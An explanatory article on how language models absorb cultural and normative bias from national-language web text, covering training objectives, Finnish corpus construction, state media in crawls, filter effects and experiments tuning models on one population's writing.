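# Cultural and normative bias in language models trained on national-language web text

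## How a language model takes on the views in its training text

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a passage. It learns to do this from a very large collection of human writing, much of it from the internet. People's writing reflects their background and culture, so the collection has a slant, which the model learns along with the grammar. Cultural bias is a systematic lean in a model's output towards the concerns, habits and assumptions of one population. Normative bias is the part of cultural bias that affects what the output presents as good, acceptable or desirable.

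Cultural and normative bias matter in practice when most of the training text comes from one place. National-language web text is internet text in the main language of one country or language community, such as Finnish discussion forums or Danish newspapers. A model trained on Finnish text will tend to write about what Finns write about, and will often express the positions most of those writers take. It will also answer questions about the year 2050, fluently and at any length. To judge whether such an answer contains information about 2050 or mainly about the people who wrote the text, we first need to know how their views got into the model.

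### From next-word prediction to an assistant

Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is unlikely to, while the reverse is true for "Can you eat". To write a passage, the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The draw is random, so the same opening can lead to different continuations.

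Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers run the model on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which only continues text. It will finish a newspaper column if given the first half, but it may follow a question with either an answer or more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web.

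Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen body of text. One type, continued pretraining, trains the model on the original next-word task with a large new body of text, often in a single language. A team can use it to make a Finnish model without training one from scratch. Post-training is the set of later stages that turn a base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the usual method, in which developers present dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, then adjust the model to make helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful ones less probable. Developers base these adjustments on example answers and on ratings from people or other models.

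### Why training copies frequencies

Training needs a score to improve. For a language model the standard score is a cost, and training tries to make it as small as possible. It is the average, over the training text, of

−log p(next word | preceding words)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. The cost has no upper limit, so ruling out something that people do in fact write is very expensive.

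Suppose the phrase "nuclear power is" occurs 100 times in the training text, with 62 favourable continuations ("safe", "our best option") and 38 unfavourable ones. Let q be the total probability that the model gives to the favourable ones. The part of the average cost that depends on q is

−0.62 log q − 0.38 log(1 − q)

and its slope, −0.62/q + 0.38/(1 − q), is zero exactly at q = 0.62. An even-handed model with q = 0.5 pays 0.693 per occurrence. The model that copies the text pays 0.664. A model that backs the majority at 99% pays 1.756, because the 38 dissenting passages keep turning up and each one costs 4.6. So the objective does not reward the model for adopting the majority view. It rewards reproducing the split.

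A language model's expected loss is lowest when its probabilities match those of its training text, however many continuations are possible. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states that this loss equals a fixed amount plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the text's distribution and the model's, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two are identical. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out that supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example texts or answers, has the same objective. Continued pretraining on Finnish text therefore pulls the model towards the frequencies in that text, but experiments are needed to measure how far this shifts the opinions in its output.

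No real model reaches the optimum. Data and model capacity are limited, and the exact phrase "nuclear power is" may occur only a handful of times, so the model has to generalise from similar phrases. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect base models to get overall rates about right. If a model put too much total probability on the passages it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down by one common factor would lower its training loss. A model that could be improved by such a simple change has not finished training. The paper reprints OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning (a kind of post-training that rewards preferred answers) and matched less closely afterwards.

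This property, calibration, is a weak requirement. Kalai and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting, where a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is right on average but doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Similarly, a model could reproduce the national split on nuclear power without being able to predict who holds which view. The training objective also doesn't measure whether a passage is true. If 62 of the 100 passages repeat a mistake, the best-scoring model repeats it 62% of the time. Because the objective counts passages, the model learns what people wrote, which can differ a good deal from what the population thinks.

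### The prompt selects among voices

The 62% in the nuclear example is an average across writers, not a view that any of them holds. Suppose 60 of the passages come from an engineers' forum, where 54 are favourable, and 40 come from an environmental campaign's pages, where 8 are. Given only the three words, the best-scoring model assigns a 62% probability to a favourable continuation. Adding text before those words changes the best answer because it gives evidence about who is probably writing. The probability rises to about 90% after a paragraph of forum talk about turbine maintenance and drops to about 20% after a campaign leaflet.

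Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, model this as a mixture. The probability of an utterance in a given context is the sum, over possible speakers, of how likely each speaker is in that context times how likely that speaker is to produce the utterance. The training text seldom labels its speakers, so predicting well requires the model to infer who is speaking from clues. They say a prompt "binds" the model to a speaker, tightly if it contains a sample of that person's conversation and loosely if it gives only a few demographic facts, which fit many different people.

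They also tested how closely models reproduce the spread of human writing, by having base models and the matching assistants continue real English conversations. On a scale where 1 means that the model's text is statistically indistinguishable from the human text, the base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on three collections, and the assistants scored substantially lower. This is good evidence for the mixture picture in English chat, but the study did not measure whether a base model gets the mix of opinions right in Danish political writing.

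### Algorithmic fidelity, and what became of it

Argyle and colleagues brought the mixture idea into social science in 2022. They argued that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, did not contain "just one bias, but *many*", each matching some part of the population, and that a suitable prompt could call up the right one. Most earlier discussion of algorithmic bias had treated it as a single property of a model, to be measured and reduced. Argyle and colleagues used the term algorithmic fidelity for how accurately a model reproduces the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances found in human subgroups.

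Their test used real respondents to American election surveys. They turned each person's survey answers (race, age, ideology, party, churchgoing and so on) into a short first-person backstory, gave it to GPT-3, and recorded the probability that the model would complete "In 2012, I voted for" with each candidate. This method, which they named silicon sampling, doesn't require web text to be representative, because the survey supplies the right mix of people and the model only has to predict the vote correctly for each kind of person.

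On average, GPT-3 gave the Republican Mitt Romney a probability of 0.391 in 2012, compared with 0.404 among the respondents. For Donald Trump, the figures were 0.432 and 0.477 in 2016, and 0.472 and 0.412 in 2020, after the training text ended. The correlation between the model's votes and those of individual respondents was between 0.90 and 0.94, but it fell to 0.02 for pure independents in 2020. This exception deserves some weight because the backstories stated party identification, and the vote of a self-described strong Republican is not hard to guess.

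Later results with assistants are less encouraging. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate the 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of values. The simulated averages were moderately close to the real ones, but the simulated respondents disagreed with one another too little, and their opinions on different questions were not related in the way real people's were.

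Post-training probably explains part of this. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls, but gave 70 and 30 when asked in a single call to describe the distribution. They also measured the share of probability on the wrong options at each training stage of OLMo-2, whose developers publish the whole pipeline. The share was 0.236 for the base model and rose with every stage of post-training, to 0.442. Continued pretraining of another model, Qwen2.5, on a huge amount of further text, mainly computer code, caused no such increase.

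Those tests state the target in the prompt, so they do not directly measure what happens to opinions that a model absorbed from its training text. The base models were also unreliable, and all of them failed on targets with five uneven options. Still, the pattern suggests that a base model may reproduce a 62 to 38 split in the text, while an assistant may turn it into something much closer to 100 to 0. The answer the assistant favors may also differ from the majority answer in the text, because post-training data bring in the norms of the people who design them, as Kang and colleagues note.

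### Bias relative to whom

In *DiSCo*, Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026) measured bias as a departure from an even spread of choices across cultures. They asked six assistants 304 questions about food, family and leisure, each with four equally valid answers typical of four different cultures. Options from the United Kingdom and the United States drew about 35% of the choices, although they were only two of the twelve cultures in the set. Ethiopia and northern Nigeria drew 3% each, where an even spread would give 8.3%. This is cultural bias, like putting toast on the breakfast table in every story. Most of it is not normative bias, which would include advising every reader that grown children ought to move out.

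Neither definition requires that the lean harm anyone. Some researchers use "bias" more narrowly. *McBE* (2025), a test of Chinese-language models, applies the word only to assumptions that harm a group. It classifies the expectation that a man entering a mosque is a Muslim, for example, as a "cultural difference".

Bias could also be measured against the views of a particular population. Cultural alignment is how closely a model's answers match that population's, usually as measured by a survey. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) measures this by comparing, for each topic, the share of a country's people who are in favour with the share of the model's responses that are in favour. By this standard, a model that reproduced Danish opinion perfectly would be perfectly aligned with Danes, but a reader in Brazil could correctly call it biased.

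### Knowing, describing and endorsing a norm

A model's output can relate to a population's norm in several ways, and studies that sound alike often test different ones.

A model "knows" a norm if it gives correct answers about what a population approves of. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested this by asking four leading models to estimate how people in 90 societies rate 150 everyday scenarios. The models severely underestimated how much societies differ, but did better on some behaviours, such as kissing and flirting.

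A model describes a norm when it attributes the norm to particular people, as in "In Sudan, a company would normally send a senior and respected person." A visitor from Oslo could write that sentence without agreeing with the norm. A model endorses the norm when it applies it without attribution. For example, a user might ask who should represent a company, without mentioning a country, and the model might recommend the most senior person because seniority is what matters.

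*The Culture Within* (2026) reports that models often failed to follow a country's actual norm when the prompt stated it without naming the country, but accepted the norm once the prompt named the country. According to the paper, naming the country turns a general claim, which conflicts with what the model otherwise treats as true, into a claim about a place.

Danes writing for other Danes rarely begin with "in Denmark, people think that". They write that something is shameful, or sensible, or the state's job. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) observes that values in language are often implicit, so deep in a culture's worldview that they feel invisible. A model trained on such national-language web text will probably learn norms mostly without attribution and reproduce them as plain statements about the world. English text about Denmark would more often attribute the norms to Danes. A model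 trained on the English text and one trained on the Danish text could therefore describe Danish norms equally accurately, while only the second stated them as facts.

### What people write about, and what they say about it

Training copies both a population's topics of concern, which are the subjects its writers keep raising, and its attitudes, which are the positions they take on those subjects. The two can vary independently. For example, two countries' texts could each be 62% favourable to nuclear power, while the subject appears in one in ten articles about the economy in the first country and one in a thousand in the second. Models trained on these texts would look identical when completing the sentence "nuclear power is", but the first would mention reactors far more often in an essay on its country's next thirty years.

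A survey question fixes the topic in advance, so it measures only attitudes. An open request for a picture of the future leaves the topic to the model, and what it writes about then depends largely on how often each subject appears in its training text. Rystrøm and colleagues mention that Danes disagree about abortion, but that it is far less contentious in Denmark than in the United States. A model could match Danish opinion on abortion exactly and still sound American if it kept bringing the subject up.

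### A language is not a country

Calling web text "national-language" assumes that the people who write in a language are the people of one country. This is nearly true of Finnish and Danish, since most people who write Finnish live in Finland and most who write Danish live in Denmark. But a collection of Finnish text will still miss most of the writing of Finland's Swedish-speaking minority.

The assumption that a language represents one country's values fails for Portuguese. Brazil has roughly twenty times as many people as Portugal, and Rystrøm and colleagues found distinct patterns of values in survey data from the two countries. Portuguese pages collected without regard to country would presumably be mostly Brazilian, and so would the perspective the model adopts by default, whichever country its developers say it represents. Arabic is an official language in more than twenty countries,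 with different governments, laws and public debates. English is even harder to link to particular countries because so many of the people who write it online are using a second language.

On the mixture view, the language of a prompt is a clue to who is speaking, and Danish is a stronger clue than English. A country's name is a separate clue, so a question in English about Egypt and a question in Arabic that names no country select different writers. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) varies prompt language and country label separately, because changing both at once would not show which one affected the answer.

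Language and country also fail to match in Singapore, which has several languages and whose survey respondents Lam and colleagues tried to simulate. Text collected in any one of those languages would leave out part of Singapore's public debate and include a good deal of debate from other countries.

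## What a country's web text contains, and who wrote it

A model can only imitate the text its developers give it, and nobody has all the text in a language. Developers start with the pages that a crawler (a program that follows links and saves what it finds) happened to collect, discard a large share of them, and add whatever archives they can get permission to use. Each step changes whose writing ends up in the collection and how much weight it carries.

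### Building a collection of Finnish text

Finnish has fewer than six million native speakers and makes up less than 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as a starting point for training data. Luukkonen, Komulainen and colleagues combined eleven sources to get enough text to train a family of Finnish models (*FinGPT*, 2023).

The first task was to find the Finnish pages. Language-identification software predicts a page's language from its characters and words. One of the team's web collections, mC4-Fi, contains the pages that such software labelled Finnish in crawls from 2013 to 2020. For another, CC-Fi, the team searched crawls up to 2022 with settings meant to miss as little Finnish as possible. A third, Parsebank, came partly from a crawl that started from registered .fi addresses. Language identification doesn't depend on where a writer lives, so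 it also keeps Finnish pages from Stockholm.

The team then removed duplicates. Their software marked a line as a duplicate if at least half of its short word sequences had appeared earlier, and discarded a document if at least half of its lines were duplicates. It looked for duplicates within each source but not between sources. Since 65% of the web addresses in mC4-Fi also occur in CC-Fi, many pages appear twice in the data.

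The team then filtered the text. Simple rules against pages full of digits or punctuation removed very little. A statistical model of good Finnish, used to find lines that did not look like standard prose, removed 15–20% of the text in the web collections and 2–5% of the social media text. A toxicity filter removed 23% of CC-Fi and 1–5% of the other sources it covered. That filter was trained on machine-translated labelled comments, so its line between rude and acceptable Finnish partly reflects people's judgments about text in another language.

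After these steps, 207 billion characters remained. The team repeated some sources to give them more weight, and counted Wikipedia and out-of-copyright literature three times.

| Source | Contents | Characters (billions) | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Fi | Web pages, crawls of 2013–2022 | 79.6 | 34.4% |
| Parsebank | Web pages, 2015–2016 | 35.0 | 22.7% |
| mC4-Fi | Web pages, crawls of 2013–2020 | 46.3 | 20.0% |
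| Suomi24 | Discussion forum, 2001–2020 | 20.6 | 8.9% |
| ePub | About 30,000 e-books | 13.5 | 5.8% |
| Lehdet | Newspaper sites and .fi pages, 2015–2021 | 5.8 | 2.5% |
| STT | News agency, 1992–2018 | 2.2 | 1.9% |
| Yle | Public broadcaster, 2011–2020 | 1.6 | 1.4% |
| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia, 2022 | 0.8 | 1.0% |
| Lönnrot | Literature, mostly from before 1950 | 0.8 | 1.0% |
| Reddit | Finland's main Reddit forum, 2009–2022 | 0.7 | 0.3% |

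General web pages supply about 77% of the training text. Suomi24, the largest social networking site in Finland, supplies six times as much as the national broadcaster. Luukkonen and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort the web pages by type. Narrative was the most common type, at 31–42%, while opinion made up 5–10% and discussion 7–15%. In CC-Fi, the largest collection, text that informs in order to persuade, such as product descriptions, was almost three times as common as opinion. Another 4% was machine translation, which may reflect the assumptions of the original's country.

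### How much of the web comes from governments

State media are news outlets that a government owns, funds or runs. They are easier to trace than most writers because their web addresses are public. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (October 2026), Li, Haider and colleagues published WorldStateMedia, a dataset of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. They matched 1,183 addresses against FineWeb (English) and FineWeb-2 (other languages), two large open training collections made from Common Crawl. They took ratings of each outlet's editorial independence from the State Media Monitor database and reduced them to "independent" or "controlled".

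| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Share from state media | Controlled outlets' share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Finnish | 36.7 million | 1.5% | 0% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The languages at the top of this table have little other text. State media supply about 30,000 Uyghur pages and about 7 million Russian ones, but the Russian pages sit among hundreds of millions of others. A high share doesn't imply propaganda either. Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, gets its state media pages entirely from independent outlets, and so does Finnish, almost without exception. (Some Uyghur and Belarusian outlets have no rating, so the remainder in the last column is not all independent.)

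State media never exceed about 0.6% of English pages, but the share of those state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in the 2013 crawl to 93% in mid-2025. Two separate changes explain most of the rise. In late 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. From late 2024, the number from independent outlets fell several-fold, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking crawlers.

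The 93% mostly reflects the decline of independent outlets, which fell from about 0.22% of all English pages to little more than 0.01%. Controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to about 0.18%, and state media as a whole shrank from 0.36% to 0.19%.

Elsewhere in the press, blocking crawlers can similarly shift a collection towards less reliable sources, even if the articles themselves don't change. Websites can list the crawlers they want to keep out in a file named robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with such a file completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

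Li and colleagues applied ratings from 2025 to every earlier year in the WorldStateMedia trend. This matters most for the United States, the largest source of English state media pages. In 2025 the database reclassified the agency behind Voice of America as controlled, so the agency's articles from 2014 count as controlled too. With the ratings from 2022, the controlled share still rises over time, from 33% to 82%. The counts also miss broadcasters with little presence on the web, as in India, and may miss old pages from outlets that have since changed web address.

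State media differ in which subjects they cover as well as in their positions. In Li and colleagues' sample, state-controlled Russian outlets had 215,984 articles in English and Ukrainian ones had 4,066. Of the 1,476 topics in these articles, more than 1,100 appeared only in the Russian outlets, including foreign subjects such as the Libyan civil war. In the two countries' own languages, nearly every topic appeared on both sides. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it.

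### Putting state media in the prompt

Li and colleagues used these articles for retrieval, not training. In retrieval, software searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. They asked four models 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in the languages of the countries that claim it and in English. The models answered with no added text, with Wikipedia articles, or with state media.

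In one condition, the model received articles only from outlets in the country whose language the question used, so a question in Russian retrieved only Russian outlets' articles. The answers then moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest when the articles were in English and written for foreigners. Bias was measured as the relative gap in agreement with Wikipedia between questions in the controlling country's language and questions in its rivals' languages. For two of the models, this gap exceeded 100%. Every model answered more consistently across languages when it received articles from all the claimants.

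Adding state media articles to the prompt lowered models' agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2. Li and colleagues describe the decreases as a loss of factuality, but they scored answers against Wikipedia, so the test favours Wikipedia as a source. The experiment is good evidence that models adopt claims from articles in the prompt. It doesn't measure the effect of having the same articles among billions of training pages. For that, Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which another team continued a model's training on Chinese state-coordinated media, which made the model more favourable to the Chinese government.

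### People who post and people who stay silent

Most web text comes from sources other than governments, and a collection without state media could still misrepresent its country's views if some groups post more than others. Suppose 400 of 1,000 adults favour a policy and 600 oppose it. If each supporter writes three posts about it and each opponent writes one, supporters produce 1,200 posts and opponents produce 600. About 67% of the posts then favour the policy, although only 40% of the adults do.

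In general, if a share s of people support the policy and each writes r times as many posts as an opponent, the favourable share of posts is

rs / (rs + 1 − s)

With 40% support, each supporter needs to write only 1.5 times as much as each opponent (r = 1.5) for supporters to produce half the posts. Support can't be calculated from the posts without knowing r. If 67% of posts are favourable, support could be 40% with supporters writing three times as much per person, 67% with everyone writing equally, or 86% with opponents writing three times as much per person. Collecting ten times as many posts would give the same 67%, and a model that copied the text perfectly would reproduce it.

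People write very unequal amounts about politics. Pew Research Center (2019) found that, over a year of public tweets by American adults, the median user never tweeted about national politics, and 69% did so once or not at all. A 2025 experiment, *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, recruited 520 Americans to discuss 20 political issues in private Reddit groups for four weeks. According to Y94's *Study finds a small minority dominates online political debates* (2025), 331 of them posted, and a few wrote most of the 5,819 comments. The silent participants found the discussions more toxic than the active ones did, and payments of up to $40 barely increased participation.

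Unequal writing distorts the balance of opinion only when people's willingness to write is related to their opinions. If 40% of people were favourable and the most talkative tenth of each side wrote everything, at the same rate, 40% of the posts would still be favourable. Oswald, Schulz and colleagues review research on social media in *The Tip of the Iceberg* (2025) and argue that such distortion is a real danger. According to Iyer's *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (2025), they are concerned that the visible minority misleads observers about both the majority's leaning and how widely opinions vary. A model trained on such posts would have the same problem.

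This research is about social media, which is a modest part of FinGPT's collection. Much of the wider web isn't personal opinion. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) gathered 10.3 million English-language websites that have a page describing their creator, and found that about three quarters belonged to organisations. A company's statements on its website about the future of its industry aren't a sample of anyone's private views, but a model learns from them in the same way as it learns from personal opinion.

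### What quality filters keep

Filtering changes the mix of text again. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) distinguishes filters that remove unwanted text, such as profanity, from filters that keep only wanted text, usually text that resembles a trusted source. Wikipedia, books and news are common choices of source, so a page can be excluded just because it is written in a different style.

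*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) tested this kind of filter on articles from American high school newspapers, matched with data about each school's area. The filter scored articles higher when they came from larger schools, from cities, and from places with better-educated residents and more expensive homes. All the articles came from student newspapers, so the differences in score can't be due to comparing journalism with forum chat.

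Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters on their websites. One was trained to favour pages like those Reddit users link to. Keeping only its top-scoring tenth of all pages retained 32% of those from news and media sites, while removing only the lowest-scoring tenth removed 31% of those by home inspectors. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, although this effect was small. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals, although the researchers had expected them to favour organisations, which can afford editors.

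Language identification also removed more pages from some groups than from others. One common program was 2.4 times as likely to drop an English page from East Asia as one from northern Europe, partly because many of the East Asian pages mixed English with another language. A Finnish collection could lose bilingual pages too, but Luukkonen and colleagues report only how much text each filter removed, not who wrote it.

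None of these filters selects posts by opinion, but they can still change the balance of opinions. If the supporters in the example above wrote less polished posts than the opponents, and a filter removed half of the supporters' 1,200 posts, the collection would be evenly split, which happens to be closer to the true 40% support.

### Old text and present opinion

Training text is always older than the model, and some of it is much older. Most Finns opposed joining NATO until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Finland became a member in April 2023. Of FinGPT's web crawls, news archives and forums, only CC-Fi and the small Reddit archive reach 2022. Most of the collection's text about NATO therefore probably predates the change, and a model that reproduced it faithfully would describe Finland as a non-member where most people oppose joining.

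*Dated Data* (2024) finds where a model's knowledge ends by measuring how well it predicts *New York Times* articles from each month. Several models trained on The Pile, an English collection whose last Common Crawl material dates from early 2020, made worse predictions for articles from that point onward. But an end date is a poor guide to the age of a typical page. A crawler in 2022 also saves pages from 2009, so Luukkonen and colleagues report when crawlers retrieved their web text, not when people wrote it.

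Repeated crawling can give old pages extra weight. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online can enter the collection many times. Li and colleagues found that their 79 million English state media articles came from 21 million distinct addresses. In the other languages, 39 million articles came from 37 million addresses, so a national collection made from FineWeb-2 has much less of this repetition.

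### Comparing the text with the model's answers

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the political slant of both training text and models to look for a connection, since auditing the text alone doesn't show that a model picked up its slant. They sampled English documents from the training collections of three open models and classified them using other language models. About 5% of the pretraining documents took a political side, with left-leaning documents outnumbering right-leaning ones by 1.7 to 2.6 to 1. The example answers used in post-training contained less politics but leaned further left, at about 6 to 1.

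They then compared the documents' stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection, with the models' answers to questions from European voting-advice websites. The average correlation was 0.88, and it was already above 0.9 for one of the base models. One would expect this if models copy their training text, but the stances of the pretraining collections also correlated with one another, at 0.96 on average. A model's answers would probably match another model's training text nearly as well, so the result can't separate the influence of a particular collection from a lean that all of them share.

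Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared models' answers with both training documents and public opinion. They used 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, for which a survey had recorded the opinions of at least 1,500 Americans per case. The models' answers correlated strongly with the stance of relevant documents in the training collections, but not with the survey. This result would be expected if some groups write more of the text than others. The evidence is limited, however, because only two of the eight models had trained on exactly the collection that the researchers examined. Llama 3 70B, which scored the documents, was also one of the models tested, so its own leanings could have affected both sides of the comparison.

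### Tracing moral answers to documents

A more direct method is to search the training text for phrases a model produces. OLMo-2's training text is public, and a tool called OLMoTrace finds word-for-word matches between the model's answers and that text. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo-2 moral dilemmas and traced 26,382 of its answers in English and about 7,000 in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

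Only about 3% of the words in the English answers matched training documents, and the figures for the other languages were similarly low. Most matches were in the model's reasoning, and only about 1% of the matching text was in its verdicts. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model generalises from its training text rather than repeating it. However, their search capped the density of matches at 0.05, which may have helped keep the measured overlap low. A small overlap also doesn't mean that the text had little influence, since a model can learn that most passages about nuclear power are favourable without repeating any of them.

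The matching documents were usually in the language of the answer (97% for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish). Many came from unlikely sources for a country's moral views. The most frequent match for the Chinese answers was a page from an essay-writing service for students in New Zealand. The Russian answers matched a Latvian news site and a page about financial trading. For Arabic, seven of the ten most frequent matches were English-language blog pages about Middle Eastern politics. Farid and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that a page caused a judgment, and the Russian list is based on only nine or fewer matches per page.

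They also argue that similar moral reasoning emerges in different languages from different documents. The reasoning they examined focused mostly on consequences in five of the six languages and on duties in Hindi. But that reasoning came from Qwen3.5-27B, while the documents came from OLMo-2, so they did not show both similar reasoning and different documents in the same model. OLMo-2 was also trained mainly on English, so its Russian answers may be quite different from those of a model trained on Russian text.

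## Experiments that train a model on one population's text

A match between a model's answers and its training text doesn't show where the answers came from, because large web collections closely resemble one another. Researchers could test this by training the same model from scratch on each of two populations' text, but most can't afford to do that with a large model. Instead, they copy an existing model, continue training each copy on a different population's text, and ask all the copies the same questions. The copies start out identical, so apart from some randomness in training, any difference between their answers comes from the added text.

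### Opinions planted in restaurant reviews

Susaiyah, Pandya and Härmä (2023), in *Opinion Mining Using Population-Tuned Generative Language Models*, proposed using such copies to replace questionnaires. One model receives further training on the writing of a population A, while a general model T stays as it was. Both continue the same opening, such as "apples are bigger than", many times. Software then counts how many continuations mention each class of things c, such as fruit or companies, and the method takes the difference:

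d(c) = s_A(c) − s_T(c)

where s_A(c) is the count for the population's model and s_T(c) the count for the general one. If the difference passes a chosen threshold, the researchers treat the link between the opening and c as an opinion of A. The subtraction is meant to remove whatever the two models share, such as English grammar.

To check the method, the researchers needed text whose opinions they already knew, so they altered about 300,000 restaurant reviews. They replaced the food with the name of an American city in negative reviews ("The Altoona was dry") and with the name of a large company in positive ones (a bank was described as juicy). Hardly anyone writes this way on the web, so a model that does so after training on the altered reviews must have learned it from them. An audit of a finished model can't rule out other sources as confidently.

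Susaiyah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT models with 125 million parameters each. After the opening "it is so delicious", the OPT model named companies 335 times and cities 94 times in 1,000 continuations. After "it is really bad", it named companies 29 times and cities 759 times. The general model named companies at most ten times and cities at most ten times after any opening. Much of the difference d(c) therefore reflects what the reviews were about, and only the contrast between cities and companies reflects an attitude. If the formula were applied to real text, it would mix a population's topics of concern with its opinions.

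The researchers then made versions of the data in which companies replaced food in different percentages of the positive reviews and cities replaced it in the rest, with the pattern reversed for negative reviews. As the percentage rose, the sentiment of generated text about companies rose too, with correlations of 0.91 for GPT-Neo, 0.92 for GPT-2 and 0.99 for OPT. Sentiment about cities fell, with correlations between −0.74 and −0.91. This partly supports the idea that training copies the frequencies in a text. However, a model that halved or doubled every difference would give the same correlations, so the experiment doesn't establish that a 62 to 38 split in the training text produces a 62 to 38 split in the generated text.

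Susaiyah and colleagues also kept a fifth of the names out of the training text. For unseen companies, the correlations were still 0.79 to 0.89. For unseen cities, they were 0.49 to 0.72, but they should have been negative because sentiment about cities was expected to fall. In a separate comparison, the fine-tuned model was more positive than the general one about all six unseen companies, by an average of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. It was more positive about three of six unseen cities and less positive about the other three. They suggest that GPT-2's earlier training data contained too little about many of the cities. They present transfer to unseen names as a general finding, but their evidence for it comes from companies.

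The researchers also trained copies of GPT-2 on real text, one on the European Parliament's plenary debates from 1999 to 2014 and others on Plato, the Bible and the Bhagavad Gita. All the models continued openings such as "I believe in" and "I do not trust in". The Parliament model wrote more positively about the earth than the general model, which the researchers attributed partly to debates on climate change. Its sentiment toward men, women and children was about the same as the general model's. Nobody compared these results with what members of the Parliament believed. The measure was also crude, because the average sentiment of sentences containing "earth" doesn't distinguish approval of the planet from approval of a climate bill.

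### Models tuned to one news outlet

Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) compared models with people in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*. They used BERT, which fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. Its original training text came only from Wikipedia and books, so it included no news from 2020. The researchers made a separate copy of BERT for each of four American outlets (CNN, Fox News, *The New York Times* and National Public Radio) and trained it on one week of that outlet's coronavirus coverage, which averaged 384 articles and about 12,600 sentences.

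Researchers turned survey questions into sentences with a gap, such as "The coronavirus outbreak is a ___ threat", and compared the probabilities of "major" and "minor". To score a word, they summed its probability over its synonyms in a copy of BERT trained on news, then divided by the word's probability in the original BERT, so that the score mainly reflected what the week's news had changed. Pew Research Center had asked its respondents for their main source of news, so the researchers could compare the scores from the copy trained on Fox with the answers of people who relied on Fox.

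The scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the shares of respondents who chose each answer. The correlation was 0.27 for the original BERT, without the news, and 0.24 for a much simpler word-sequence model trained on the same news. Both the news and BERT's general knowledge of language therefore improved the match. When synonyms were not counted, the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.19. Counting synonyms improved the match more than training on a week of news did, so the result depends a fair amount on the method used to extract an opinion from the model.

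The 0.46 also pools all questions and outlets. Part of it could come from a model learning only that the virus was dangerous, which every outlet reported and most people believed. There is some sign that the copies also picked up differences between outlets. The Fox copy gave more weight to a "minor" threat than the CNN copy did, and the sentences most similar to that description mostly agreed with it in the Fox articles but mostly contradicted it in the CNN articles. The match was better for *Times* readers (0.54) than for Fox's audience (0.38), though the margins of error overlap. Only 22% of Fox's audience got their news mainly from the web.

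Chu and colleagues stress that they did not measure whether the news caused people's opinions. People choose outlets they already agree with, so a copy of BERT trained on Fox could match Fox viewers even if Fox never changed anyone's mind. The researchers did control BERT's training, so they could attribute changes in the model to it.

Their second study used copies trained on economic news and 22 questions from the University of Michigan's monthly consumer confidence surveys, over 24 months. The match was poor overall, with a correlation of 0.10, but it depended heavily on the kind of question.

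| Question about | Correlation with survey answers |
|---|---|
| The country's economy so far | 0.38 |
| The country's economy in future | 0.26 |
| The respondent's own finances in future | 0.13 |
| The respondent's own finances so far | −0.27 |

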